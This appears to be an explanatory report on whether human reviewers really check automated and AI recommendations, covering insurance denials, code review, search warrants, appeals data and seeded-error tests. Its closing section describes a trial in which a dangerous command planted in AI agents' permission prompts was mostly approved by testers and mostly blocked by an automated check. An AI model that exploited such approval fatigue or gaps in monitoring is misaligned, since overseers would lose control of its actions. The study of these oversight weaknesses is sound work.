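How much time a doctor needs depends on what she is supposed to decide. According to Cigna's statement in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. A few seconds may be enough to check whether a code is on a list, but the software has already done that, so the doctor adds very little. The codes may not show whether a particular patient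 needed the test. In one case ProPublica followed, a vitamin D test confirmed the deficiency the patient's doctor had suspected, but by the former employees' account, the doctor who signed the denial would not have seen the result.

ProPublica's reporting also suggests why Cigna didn't give its doctors more time. Former executives said an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected 17,800 more denials a year and savings of about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. At those prices, a full review would have cost more than it saved. The former executive who led the design of PxDx said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

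Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Under their insurance plans, a medical director was to decide whether care was medically necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument that an algorithm may make this decision as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

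At that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so his ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors spent. He also dismissed the patients' direct claim for benefits and found no genuine dispute that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027.

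PxDx uses a fixed rule, not machine learning. Cigna (2023) called it software but "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" in a press release, and again denied that it was an algorithm in its answer to the lawsuit (Cigna, 2025). A programmer would call any set procedure for matching codes an algorithm, but the company's critics also describe PxDx as comparing codes with a list. The case is still relevant to AI systems because a doctor with 1.2 seconds couldn't examine the output of either a fixed rule or an AI system.

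### A software company that doubled its output

Review time can also run short when work grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before it becomes part of the shared code.

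The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to developers adopting AI tools and using them more, because little changed on the date of the order. Across the company, pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
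|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did at least as much work as they had earlier. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many as before without comment. But for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from roughly 11 to about 99.

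The fall in comments doesn't prove that people were reading less, because a reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. After allowing for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month. They also attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision, so reviewers weren't simply approving AI-written code without checking it. The shortage of reviewers seems to have affected all kinds of code.

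In a wider comparison, volume also seems to explain lower review rates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for most of it.

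At the company that He and colleagues studied, quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. This could mean that the lost human reviews would have found little, either because the code was good or because the AI reviewers caught the faults.

But the same figures could hide a decline. The merge rate could stay the same if review became more lenient and let through worse code. Reverts happen only after somebody notices a fault, and people were reading a smaller share of the code. The share of reverts can also fall simply because the total number of pull requests has grown. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. They found that more work of every kind followed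 AI-written code, but once they allowed for that increase, developers were no more likely to follow it with a fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Organisations can also discourage interventions without forbidding them. The British Home Office has a tool that recommends action on immigration cases. In 2024 The Guardian reported, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one without giving a reason. The Home Office described the tool as rules-based, which would mean it does not use machine learning, and said that a person remained responsible for each decision.

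Requiring an explanation discourages arbitrary decisions and can help the organisation find faults in the tool. But if only rejections need one, rejecting a recommendation takes more work than approving it. Suppose a benefits caseworker needs 15 minutes to write her reasons. At 2.2 minutes a file, she could review about seven other files in that time. The office as a whole could spare the time, since overriding seven recommendations a day would take less than a tenth of its review time. But a caseworker whose manager counts her files per hour might decide not to override a recommendation in a doubtful case.

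A target can also put pressure on reviewers. naviHealth, owned by the American health group UnitedHealth, used a program that predicted how long patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth replied that the program was a guide to the care a patient might need and did not make coverage decisions. Unlike PxDx, which used a fixed list, the program based its predictions on records of similar past patients, although that alone doesn't make it machine learning.

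For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it would have left staff almost no room to use their own judgement. If it applied to the average, they could have given one patient an extra week only by shortening other stays. In both cases, staff might see that a prediction was wrong and still follow it, so the low number of changes would be weak evidence of the program's accuracy.

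Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that accepting the system's answer can be a rational response to time pressure and productivity targets. He wants public bodies to make sure that officials can use their right to override in practice. This is an opinion article, but the benefits office can check whether it meets that standard by asking how overriding a recommendation affects a caseworker's workday and performance figures.

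Because the catch rate is d times a, removing one constraint may achieve little while the other remains. Suppose caseworkers have time to recognise only 12.6% of errors and act on only 10% of those. With 200 errors a month, each remedy would have the following effect.

| Remedy | Detection rate | Action rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 10% | 3 |
| Enough staff to check every file | 70% | 10% | 14 |
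| Freedom to act on errors | 12.6% | 90% | 23 |
| Both | 70% | 90% | 126 |

An office that hired 14 more caseworkers but left the override rules unchanged would catch only 11 more errors a month, and might wrongly conclude that human review doesn't work.

### Blame without power

When an error gets past review, the caseworker's name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

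The three caseworkers could check at most 90 files a day, so at least 410 of each day's approvals record a check that nobody had time to make. If one of those approvals leads to an eviction, an investigator will find the approver's name in the file, but not the decision to give three people the work of 17. Similarly, Cigna's denial letters carried the signatures of individual doctors, but other people had designed the process and set up the monthly scorecards that tracked how many cases each doctor cleared.

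Elish's idea doesn't clear the reviewer of all responsibility. A doctor who signs thousands of denials knows roughly how long she spends on each, and she could object or refuse. How much blame she deserves depends partly on the consequences she would have faced for refusing and whether she told anyone who could change the process.

Fear of blame can raise or lower the intervention rate, depending on what is punished. If an office punishes caseworkers for errors they approved but not for delays, they have a reason to send back anything doubtful, and the rate should rise. Approving is safer for them when the office punishes slow work and rarely traces errors to a person.

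### What each constraint predicts

If reviewers lack time, the intervention rate should fall as the queue grows. Caseworkers would stop more recommendations on quiet days than on busy ones, and a typical review would last about as long as the workload allows, even when a real check would take much longer.

If caseworkers lack information, they will probably catch errors visible on the screen, such as an impossible rent, and miss those that appear only in a document they can't open. Extra time alone would make little difference. They may ask for the documents or send files back to get them, and their catch rate will probably rise soon after the office gives them access.

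If reviewers lack authority, there should be signs that they recognised errors and approved them anyway. A caseworker might write a doubt in the notes, email a supervisor, or spend 20 minutes on a recommended refusal before approving it unchanged. If only supervisors may change a recommendation, they will make all the interventions. A lack of recorded doubts is weaker evidence that reviewers have enough authority, because people stop recording objections that nobody answers.

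The simplest comparison is with quiet days. On a day with 50 files, the three caseworkers would have more than 21 minutes for each. If they still approve everything, lack of time that day can't be the reason. They may lack documents or authority, the recommendations may be right, or they may have kept a habit from when the queue was long.

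## Records that tell the explanations apart

The benefits office has other evidence about the month in which nobody intervened. Its software recorded when each caseworker opened and approved each file, supervisors have old emails about disputed cases, and applicants have sent in complaints. These records should look different depending on which of the three explanations is right. Any one record can mislead, so the office has to compare several before it decides why its intervention rate is zero.

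### Review time and difficult files

The time between opening a file and approving it means little unless the office also considers how difficult the file was. To estimate difficulty, the office could count the pages of evidence or the applicant's sources of income, or simply separate renewals from refusals. Caseworkers who check their files should take longer over a refusal with four payslips than over a pensioner's renewal, unless they have to rush both because of a long queue.

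Utah's electronic search warrant system keeps a detailed record of this kind. Police officers apply through the system, and a judge reads the officer's sworn statement (affidavit) and approves or denies the search. The system logs to the second when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides. de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed about 33,500 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. The proposals came from police officers, not an AI system, but the judge's job was similar to the caseworker's.

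Judges approved over 93% of the warrant applications at first submission and 98% eventually. Those rates could result from careful officers or careless judges. According to the logged times, half of all reviews took about three minutes or less, and judges approved about one warrant in ten within a minute. The correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.066 when length included only the words that set out the facts of the case.

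This doesn't prove that the judges weren't reading. Length was related to review time at a statistically significant level once the researchers controlled for other features of the warrant and the judge. A few applications that judges left open for hours could also have weakened the correlation. The typical approved affidavit had 979 words, and the typical approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. To read every word in that time, a judge would have to read about 345 words a minute. The average adult reads 238, but an experienced judge could probably manage the faster speed.

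The fastest approvals are harder to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a request of nearly 2,700 words for a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. To read all of it in that time, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute.

When The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported on very short reviews, court officials suggested innocent reasons for the speed. A judge who has denied a warrant needs little time to check the corrected version, and an officer may repeat the same facts in several applications. De Figueiredo and colleagues later tested both explanations. The median approval time rose by three seconds when they left out resubmissions and fell slightly when they left out affidavits that closely resembled others.

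The Utah Judiciary disputes the findings. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and its own figures show an average review of about 12 minutes. Much of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, because a few very long reviews raise a mean but barely affect a median. The study's mean was about nine minutes, even without the 17 longest reviews. The judiciary didn't specify the inaccuracies in its statement to the station, so it is hard to judge how much they matter.

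A benefits office would face similar problems. Its timer would keep running while a caseworker answered the phone, and would not count the time she spent reading a document in another program. If managers used the times to judge staff, caseworkers could leave files open longer.

An analysis of review times should also avoid comparing approvals with interventions. Utah's judges typically spent 6 minutes 54 seconds on a denial, more than twice as long as on an approval. They may have read doubtful applications more closely, but the recorded time also included entering a reason for the denial.

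### Documents opened

A log of the documents a caseworker opened is easier to interpret. If a refusal depends on four payslips and she opened none of them, she didn't compare them with the recommendation. Suppose caseworkers opened the payslips in 40 of the month's 500 refusals. Unless the payslips were also visible somewhere else, caseworkers could have noticed a misread payslip in only 8% of refusals, however skilled they were.

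An opened document is much weaker evidence, because the caseworker may only have glanced at it. A caseworker may also have good reason not to open a document, for example when the screen already shows the relevant part of the payslip or a tax record settles the question. The office should therefore decide in advance which documents each kind of decision depends on, and count only those.

Caseworkers who are checking should open these documents, and more of them for harder files. Those who approve without checking will leave them unopened even when they have time. If caseworkers can't get the documents, the log may show failed attempts to open them or requests for documents that never arrived.

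### Reasons for approval

Software often asks for a reason only when a reviewer rejects something. In Utah, a judge has to give a reason to deny a warrant application, but can approve one by sending back a warrant that the system has largely filled in. De Figueiredo and colleagues describe an application in which the officer entered a phone in the field for the premises to search. A judge approved it in 39 seconds, and the resulting warrant allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone but did not identify its owner. The researchers think the mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who had to write one sentence about why police needed that phone might well have noticed it.

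The benefits office could ask caseworkers to write a sentence with each approval, naming the fact that decided the case. At a minute each, 10,000 sentences would take 167 hours, or nearly half of its three caseworkers' review time for the month. It could instead ask for reasons on all 500 refusals and a random 5% of the other files, which would take about 16 hours. For the random files, the request should appear only after the caseworker has clicked "approve". If it appeared earlier, she could read those files carefully and skip the rest.

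The most informative written reasons mention something in the documents that the AI system's summary left out, because the caseworker can't have copied it from the summary. Hundreds of identical reasons suggest that nobody was checking. Some caseworkers who lack documents or authority may write that a bank statement was missing or that only a supervisor could change the amount. But reasons can mislead, because a careful caseworker may write only "correct" and a careless one may get a chatbot to write a convincing paragraph.

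### Differences between reviewers and between days

If the software assigns files at random, the three caseworkers receive similar work, and large differences in how long they take or what they open must come from the caseworkers themselves. If one opens the payslips in 90% of refusals and the other two open them in 5%, the office knows that at least one person had the time and documents to check, and that the other two probably weren't checking.

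Most Utah judges had a median review time of two to four minutes, but in the most extreme cases, a judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in the same district. Some judges approved nearly every application while others in their district approved fewer than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude from these differences that judges as a group were not simply rubber-stamping applications, but that those who approved everything may have treated review as a formality.

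However, the applications did not reach the judges at random. Several police officers told the researchers that they held applications back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers did this mostly with weak applications, the stricter judges received stronger ones, and the gap in approval rates understates how much the judges' standards differ.

Matching records are harder to interpret. Three caseworkers with the same record may all be careful, all be careless, or all lack the same permission they need to intervene.

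Comparing busy and quiet days helps identify a shortage of time. Utah's judges had other urgent work when they were on warrant duty, including arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions. Warrant applications also rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019. Some of the short reviews may therefore be due more to workload than to indifference. The benefits office should record the length of the queue whenever a caseworker opens a file. It should also compare files of similar difficulty, because caseworkers who clear the easy files on busy days will otherwise seem to be rushing.

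### What happened to earlier interventions

The office's intervention rate may have fallen to zero over time. Suppose caseworkers stopped 40 recommendations in the spring, supervisors restored 36 of them, and by June nobody was stopping anything. The caseworkers may have concluded that intervening was pointless, or that the system was usually right. To find out, the office can have someone decide the 36 cases again without seeing what the caseworker or supervisor decided. If most of the restored recommendations were wrong, the supervisors had in effect taught caseworkers not to intervene.

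The dates of the interventions also matter. A sudden stop after a software fix suggests that the system improved, but if interventions declined gradually without any fix or new instruction, caseworkers may have gotten into the habit of approving everything.

The EDPS warns that reviewers may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later proves correct. The office should therefore check whether intervening had consequences for the caseworker, such as delays to her other files or a reprimand. It should also ask former staff, because the people who objected most may have left.

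### Complaints and appeals

Applicants sometimes find errors that caseworkers missed. When a tribunal reverses a refusal, its reasons may show whether the mistake was visible in the file or only in a document the caseworker couldn't open. But most people who receive a wrong decision may never challenge it.

Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the public health insurance for older Americans, has unusually good figures on this. Its insurers require approval, called prior authorisation, before patients receive some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers denied 7.7% of requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

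People are more likely to appeal a denial if they have a strong case, a determined doctor or a great deal to lose. The denials they appeal therefore aren't typical, and the 80.7% figure can't be applied to all denials. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

Insurers overturned about 9.3% of all denials (80.7% of the 11.5% that were appealed). If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong is between 9.3%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, and 97.8%, if all of them were. Appeals alone can't narrow this range, because 88.5% of denials were never appealed.

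The appeal rate also varies for reasons unrelated to error. It was 7.5% in 2019, and in 2024 it ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. An insurer whose patients rarely appeal will have few reversals even if its decisions are poor.

Newer figures are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. That figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large Medicare Advantage insurers, so it doesn't show that the rate fell from 80.7%. The new rules don't require these insurers to publish the number of appeals, so 11.5% is still the latest figure for the share of denials appealed. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

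The share overturned also depends on whether someone outside the insurer reviews its decisions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. That doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care, the privately run part of the public insurance for people on low incomes, where insurers overturned 47%. The health department's inspector general, cited by KFF, suggests that the prospect of independent review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more carefully.

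Successful appeals are most useful to the benefits office as leads. Five reversals involving the same employer's payslips would point to a fault that the office could look for in other files. The number of successful appeals is roughly a minimum for the number of wrong refusals, but it is almost useless for estimating wrong awards, because hardly anyone appeals against receiving too much money. Legal challenges to Utah's search warrants have the same weakness. The state court administrator called them a check on the system, but told The Salt Lake Tribune that they were rare.

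### Blind re-review

In blind re-review, someone re-examines a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. Unlike the other records, it gives a direct estimate of how many decisions were wrong.

The office would choose approved files with a random number generator, so that nobody could pick only the tidy ones. It would remove the recommendation, the caseworker's name and notes, and the decision letter, but keep every document that was available on the date of the decision. A second examiner would then decide each case, taking as much time as the case needed. The blinding matters because the mammography experiments showed that a wrong suggestion can bias an expert towards the wrong answer.

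A senior panel would review each case where the examiner's decision differed from the original, again without knowing which was which, and decide which was right under the rules. It should also check some of the cases where the two decisions agreed, because both may contain the same error.

Suppose the office re-reviews 400 of its 10,000 approvals and finds eight wrong decisions. The estimated error rate is 8/400, or 2%. A standard formula for the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

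(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of wrong decisions in the sample (0.02), n is the sample size (400) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 1.0% to 3.9%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 3.4%, but it is less accurate when a sample contains only a few errors.

The month's approvals therefore probably include between about 100 and 390 wrong decisions. Because caseworkers approved everything, the error rate among approvals is also the error rate of the system's recommendations. As in the earlier audit example, the system's reliability can't fully explain why caseworkers never intervened, but the errors don't show whether they failed to look or were unable to act.

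At 12 minutes a file, 400 files would take 80 hours, or about 13 days for one examiner who reviews for six hours a day. An office that can't spare that much time every month could spread the sample over a quarter.

The examiner also makes mistakes, which matter more when errors are rare. If she wrongly disputes 1% of the correct decisions, she will report about four errors that aren't real, and the panel has to identify them. If she notices only 70% of the real errors, finding eight would imply that the sample contains about 11, or 2.9%.

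### Sampling by consequence

A random sample of 400 files would contain only about 20 refusals. If one of those were wrong, the interval for the error rate among refusals would run from 0.9% to 23.6%, which is too wide to be useful. The office could instead draw 200 refusals and 200 other decisions.

| | Refusals | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the month | 500 | 9,500 |
| Files re-reviewed | 200 | 200 |
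| Wrong decisions found | 12 | 3 |
| Estimated error rate | 6% | 1.5% |
| Estimated wrong decisions in the month | 30 | 143 |

For refusals, the interval is now about 3.5% to 10.2%. Adding the estimated wrong decisions in both groups gives 173 in 10,000, an overall error rate of about 1.7%. The raw sample rate of 15/400, or 3.75%, is too high because refusals make up half of the sample but only 5% of the month's decisions. The overall rate looks similar to the earlier estimate, but the office now knows that refusals are much more likely to be wrong.

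### When experts disagree

Some cases, such as the one about the brother's loan, have no single right answer. If the office uses a single examiner and counts every disagreement with that examiner as an error, it will blame the system for choices that many experts would defend.

The office can separate wrong decisions from disputable ones by having two examiners decide each file independently. Suppose both examiners disagree with the approved decision in eight of the 400 files, and only one disagrees in another 20. The office could report that 2% of the decisions were wrong in both examiners' view and another 5% were open to dispute. The total, 7%, is a sensible upper figure if the office wants to be strict.

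The disputed cases are useful evidence that a rule is unclear. The office could clarify the rule for both the caseworkers and the system. Until it does, it shouldn't expect caseworkers to catch such cases as errors.

### When the outcome comes later

Blind re-review shows whether a decision was right on the evidence available at the time, but later evidence may show that the decision was wrong. If a tax record arrives in November and reveals that an applicant hid a second job, the September award was mistaken, even though a careful reviewer could not have known that from the file at the time. The office should record such cases separately from errors that a reviewer could have caught.

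Later outcomes also take time to emerge. In October, the office might know of 30 reversed refusals from March and four from September only because applicants have had longer to appeal the March decisions. A fair comparison would count reversals within a fixed period, such as six months after each decision. Managers would then have to wait until the end of March for September's figure, but they could have the re-review results within weeks.

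### The predictions compared

The table shows what the office would expect to find under each explanation. The column for a reliable system is for the case where caseworkers are still checking its work.

| Record | The system is reliable | Reviewers approve without checking | Reviewers lack time, information or authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Longer for harder files | Short for easy and hard files | Limited by the queue, or long before an unchanged approval if they lack authority |
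| Documents opened | Those the decision depends on | Few, even when there is time | Fewer as the queue grows, or failed attempts to open them |
| Reasons for approval | Specific facts from the file | Stock phrases or the AI's own summary | Missing documents, deadlines or the need for a supervisor |
| Differences between reviewers | Mostly in speed | Large if habits differ | Small if everyone faces the same limits |
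| Busy and quiet days | Few errors on either | Little checking on either | More checking on quiet days, if time is the problem |
| Earlier interventions | Stopped after a fix | Faded without a fix | Stopped after supervisors reversed or discouraged them |
| Complaints and appeals | Few succeed | More succeed, over errors visible in the file | More succeed, over unseen documents or doubts that staff had noted |
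| Blind re-review | Few or no errors | Errors that a careful reader can find | Errors that a reader with enough time and documents can find |

An office may match more than one column. If blind re-review finds almost no errors but caseworkers never open a payslip, the system is reliable and its reviewers aren't checking it. Applicants are safe for now, but the caseworkers wouldn't notice if an update made the system worse. The office would need to seed the queue with known errors to measure how many its caseworkers catch.

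### Where to begin

The office should first confirm that its caseworkers could have intervened. It can check how many outputs waited for approval, have a caseworker try to change a recommendation in a test file, and compare the time a proper check takes with the time caseworkers have. These steps take a day or two. If the software rejects the change, the zero intervention rate reflects a missing permission and is not evidence about the system's accuracy.

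A formal review body can also lack this power. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so counting the group's interventions would not have shown whether the grades were fair.

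The office should next estimate the error rate by blind re-review, starting with the most consequential decisions. It should do this before studying its caseworkers' behaviour, because short review times are more concerning at an error rate of 2% than at 0.01%. If the rate is very low, the office may not need to monitor individual caseworkers closely.

If there are errors, the office can then check the documents opened, the review times and the reasons given for signs that caseworkers examined the files. Suppose caseworkers can change any recommendation, re-review finds an error rate of 2%, and they opened the payslips in only 8% of refusals. If they opened them no more often on quiet days, habit becomes the most likely cause. If the share rose to 70% on those days, the office should hire people or reduce the number of files before it blames anyone.

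### What to record and what to leave out

The office can do this only if it keeps the recommendation, the human decision and the final outcome as separate entries. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to their effects. For each file, the benefits office would need to log:

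- the type of case, how serious an error would be, and how the software assigned the file;
- the system's version, its recommendation and the documents it used;
- a code for the reviewer, and what she had permission to see and change;
- when the file arrived, when she opened it and when she decided, with the length of the queue at the time;
- which of the relevant documents she opened or tried to open;
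- her decision, any change she made, and her reason if the software asked for one;
- whether a supervisor reversed the decision, and when it took effect;
- any later complaint, appeal or correction, with its date and result;
- whether the file was part of a re-review sample, and what the examiners found.

An organization should keep the full file for interventions as well as approvals. In Utah, state agencies didn't keep denied and withdrawn applications for long, so the researchers could obtain the text of only the approved ones and couldn't compare them with those that judges had stopped.

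Such a log is also a detailed record of how each caseworker spends her day. Managers could use it to punish slow workers, which would encourage the hurried approvals they were trying to detect. Staff who feel watched may open every document without reading it. Blind re-review also reduces applicants' privacy, because another person reads their bank statements.

The office can limit these drawbacks. It doesn't need keystrokes or screen recordings, and it can measure most patterns from a sample of files. It could store reviewers' codes separately from their names, delete the detailed timings after a few months, and promise not to use them in decisions about pay or discipline. Laws that require logs may set a minimum period for keeping some of the other entries.

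Replacing names with codes does little to protect people in a small team. De Figueiredo and colleagues gave each Utah judge an arbitrary number, but still combined the three smallest districts in their charts because readers might have recognised a judge. The benefits office has only three caseworkers, and any manager who knows which of them works on Fridays could probably identify all three. The office should have someone outside their line of management analyse the individual records and report only team-level results.

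## Testing reviewers with known errors

If the benefits office's system makes only ten errors a month, blind re-review will reveal little about how often caseworkers catch them. The office can find out by placing outputs it knows are wrong, called seeded errors or seeds, in the review queue and counting how many the caseworkers catch. If they catch 24 of 60 seeds, their catch rate for errors of that kind is about 40%.

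This calculation doesn't need an estimate of the system's error rate, because the person who made the seeds knows that each recommendation is wrong. In an ordinary month, the office doesn't know how many chances its caseworkers had to catch an error. It can count the seeds, even if the system itself is almost perfect. *Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists a similar method, "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information, as one option for making sure that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

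### Making and placing the seeds

The best seeds copy the system's own mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated research is likely to contain errors unlike those people make, which reviewers may struggle to spot. If the same is true of benefits decisions, an office that invents the mistakes a tired clerk would make may be testing caseworkers on the wrong kind of error. It could instead copy errors that blind re-review has found. But caseworkers approved those errors, so the seeds should also include examples of any errors they normally catch.

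The planted errors should also include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made each of the seven missed errors by deleting something from the paper. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a caseworker could also find a wrong figure easier to notice than an omission, such as a child missing from the household. Litvak also points out that nobody knows how closely planted errors match the mix of errors in real papers.

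The office should sort the planted errors by severity and report the share caught in each group separately. Caseworkers who catch every misspelt address but miss every wrongful refusal could still have a respectable average catch rate. Someone who didn't create the planted errors should also check that each one is really an error and that a caseworker could detect it from the file.

The seeds should then go into the ordinary queue at random times and look like any other file. To protect applicants, the office could base them on closed cases with invented names, and set the software to block any letter or payment that a seed would trigger. It should test this block before the first seed goes out. It should also leave seeds out of the published intervention rate, since they would raise it without any change in how caseworkers treat real files.

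For each seed, or file with a planted error, the software records what the caseworker did, how long she took and which documents she opened. Returning the file for an unrelated document doesn't count as catching the error. Afterwards someone tells her about the seed and, if she approved it, asks whether she had noticed the error. Suppose caseworkers stop six of 60 seeds, and say they noticed the error in another 20 but thought only a supervisor could change it. The detection rate would be 43% (26 of 60 errors noticed), and the action rate 23% (six of those 26 stopped). People may claim to have noticed an error once they know it was there, so a doubt the caseworker wrote in the file before she was told is better evidence.

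Researchers can also measure detection by asking reviewers about every output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts rate teaching videos with help from an AI judge. The researchers altered some of the judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, discarded eight alterations that failed their checks, and kept 26. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

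The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with an altered score, and Dong and colleagues infer that they often recognised a bad score without acting on it. But the experts had rated each video before they saw the judge's score, so they could reject an altered score by keeping their own rating. In casework, a wrong recommendation goes through unless the caseworker intervenes.

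### How many seeds to use

If caseworkers catch none of 60 errors the office planted, their catch rate is below about 5% by the rule of three. That is enough to show that review is failing for that kind of error.

Showing that review works well takes almost as many seeds. For the office to claim a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, caseworkers must catch all 59 seeds in a test of 59. Caseworkers with a true catch rate of exactly 95% would do this only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). A test that allows one miss needs 93 seeds to support the same claim.

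Most results will fall between these extremes. The table gives the Wilson interval for a team that catches 60% of its seeds.

| Seeds | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 41% to 77% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

About 100 seeds therefore give an estimate to within roughly ten percentage points either way. The office would need about 400 to halve that margin.

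These figures apply to one kind of error. If only ten of the 60 seeds are wrongful refusals and caseworkers catch none, the upper limit on the share of wrongful refusals they catch is 26%, not 5%. As with approvals, results from only three caseworkers aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

At 12 minutes each, 60 seeds would take 12 hours to check properly, or two-thirds of the whole team's review time for a day. An office that can't spare that much time in one month could spread the seeds over several, as long as the system and review process stay the same.

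### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest planted-error trial on the approval of AI agents' actions. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it could do no harm.

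Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The Wilson interval is 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance can't explain much of the result. About 17% blocked the command when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But Anthropic gives no group sizes for the two percentages and doesn't explain how the vendor decided when the command would appear. If testers who clicked faster got through more prompts, those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

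The company also ran its automated check on the same commands, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that it had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so the testers would have added very little. But the post gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

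The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on a real project. A destructive command couldn't have deleted their own work, and some may have assumed that a study wouldn't let them do anything harmful. Their expertise is also unclear, since they are described as professional testers in the article but as "paid developers" in the caption on Anthropic's chart. The trial covered only clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how well people would catch subtler problems, such as a correct-looking change that introduces a security fault.

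Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting the automated check. That is a reason to want the test repeated independently, though only a very large reporting bias could turn a good catch rate into 13.6%.

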